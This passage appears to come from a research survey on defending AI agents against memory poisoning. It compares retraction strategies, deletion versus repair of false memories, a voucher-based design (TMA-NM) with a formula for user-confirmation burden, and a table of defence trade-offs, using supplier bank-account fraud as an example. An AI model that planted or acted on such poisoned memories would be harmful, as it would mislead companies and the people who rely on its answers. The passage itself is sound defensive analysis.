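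Retraction by source can also remove many true claims. Xu and colleagues compared three ways to withdraw poisoned documents, and all three caught every poisoned document. Withdrawing everything from the same source caused about 83% collateral removal of clean content, withdrawing the same batch caused about 43%, and withdrawing only the affected items caused none. The last option requires the operator to know exactly which items are false. *MemSecBench* scores repair and preservation separately, and an agent passes the preservation test only if every required harmless memory survives in some form.

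The lie may also have spread. Lin and colleagues warn that poisoned content can remain in summaries, search indices and copies after an apparent clean-up. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds derived rules and cached plans, and argues that recovery should cover everything derived from the lie. Restoring a backup can also bring the lie back, so Xu and colleagues recommend keeping a lasting record of each withdrawal.

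When Gao and colleagues deleted a planted false record and repeated the search, the agent returned to clean behaviour in more than 90% of the cases they analysed at the first three difficulty levels. However, they knew which record to delete, and deletion works only if the right answer is still available.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a case in which deleting bad memories wasn't enough. An agent had recorded the wrong label for a button on a web page, then stored a factual statement and a short answer based on that mistake. With methods that only deleted memories, the agent had to guess, and it gave other wrong labels. The paper's own method also repeated the steps that had depended on the bad record, including looking at the page again, and recovered the correct label. This kind of repair also needs outside evidence, and the page may have changed by the time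 the agent checks it again.

In the supplier cases, a reversible memory can accept all four claims immediately, which benefits both honest suppliers. If a fraudster has replaced a correct account, the operator can restore the old one, provided the memory archived it. If he supplied an account where none was on file, deleting it leaves the company with no account to pay until it finds the real one. A memory that keeps rejected claims can also undo a wrongful rejection by reinstating the genuine notice once the supplier complains.

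But none of this recovers money paid to a fraudster. If a supplier invoices every two weeks and takes five weeks to report that it hasn't been paid, the company may have made three payments to the wrong account before anybody retracts the memory. An agent also can't recall a customer list it has emailed to a stranger, or advice somebody has already acted on. Reversal works best for drafts, internal records and settings that an administrator can restore. For other actions, the company could allow time for reversal, for instance by holding the first payment to any new account for a week, though honest suppliers would also have to wait.

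### Does TMA-NM keep full utility?

Louck's TMA-NM comes closest to an apparent escape from the trade-off. In the main tests, it stopped every attack and kept what Louck calls 100% legitimate utility, the same as an agent without a defence. The content judge couldn't achieve both at any setting.

The comparison is consistent with the limit on filters because TMA-NM has more information than the judge, including which channels the company trusts and whether independent parties have confirmed a value. The 100% also excludes legitimate actions without two vouchers. TMA-NM sent all of these to the user, while the undefended agent carried them out by itself. The two agents have equal utility only if asking the user for confirmation doesn't reduce utility.

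Let f be the share of legitimate actions that depend on an untrusted value, and s the share of those for which enough vouchers exist. The user then has to confirm a share

f(1 − s)

of all legitimate actions. Suppose f is 20%. If two vouchers each have a 90% chance of knowing the fact, independently of each other, s is 81% and the user confirms 3.8% of actions. For the very new facts considered earlier, s is only 9% and the user confirms 18.2%. The burden is therefore greatest for the newest facts. Louck names the availability of vouchers in real deployments as a question for future work, so nobody can yet put measured values into this formula.

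Requiring more vouchers increases the burden. Louck recommends two for routine actions the company can reverse, at least three for large payments, permission changes and bulk data exports, and a fresh authorisation from the user for the most dangerous actions. This is a sensible use of people's time, but the agent can do least by itself when the stakes are high and the fact is new.

Louck argues that a company should want the confirmations when payment details come from outside. That is convincing for a supplier's bank account, since a careful clerk would call the supplier anyway, but less so for a changed meeting time or the delivery address of a cheap parcel. The claim of full utility is fair if it means that TMA-NM doesn't permanently block legitimate actions, but the agent may still have to check new information with the user before using it, even when the information is true. Motwani's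 similar gate needed one exchange with the user for every outside fact the agent acted on.

Designs differ most in which drawbacks they leave and whom those drawbacks affect. The table is based on the assumption that the new truth and the new lie look alike when they arrive. The entries for the retrieval quota are predictions, because nobody has published a test of it.

| Design | New truth | New lie | Cost that remains | Who bears it |
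|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | Usable at once | Usable at once | Every successful lie | The company and people who rely on its agent |
| Refuse everything new | Lost | Stopped | Missing and outdated facts | Honest newcomers, and the company when it pays closed accounts |
| Filter that reads the claim | Accepted at the same rate as the lie | Accepted at the same rate as the truth | Errors that add up to about 100% | Honest newcomers and victims of fraud, in proportions the designer chooses |
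| Waiting for agreement or a track record | Delayed | Delayed, unless the attacker is patient or uses many names | Time, and truths that only one source reports | Newcomers with little to report |
| Check with a live system or registry | Usable after the check | Usually stopped | Fees, staff time, outdated registries, and claims that nobody can check | The company, and suppliers who wait |
| Origin labels with vouchers (Louck) | Automatic with enough vouchers, otherwise after confirmation | Can't drive an action unless vouchers or users are wrong | Confirmations and biased answers | Users and people who act on the answers |
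| Displaying conflicts (Khan and colleagues) | Visible beside the incumbent | Visible beside the incumbent | Judging which claim is right, and lies that fill gaps | The agent's users, particularly those dealing with new suppliers |
| Quota for untrusted memories | Reaches the model if a slot is free | Reaches the model if a slot is free | Lies that take all the slots | People who rely on the answers |
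| Immediate use with later promotion (StepLearn) | Usable in the current episode | Usable in the current episode | Harm in the first episode, and long trials for rare rules | Whoever the first mistake affects |
| Visibility with a deadline (Xu and colleagues) | Visible at once, but may disappear | Visible until the deadline, or longer if the verifier errs | Brief exposure and gaps in honest content | Readers and honest publishers |
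| Retraction by source | Usable at once | Usable until somebody discovers it | Actions that nobody can undo, and true claims deleted with the lie | Victims of the first mistakes, and honest writers who share a source with the attacker |
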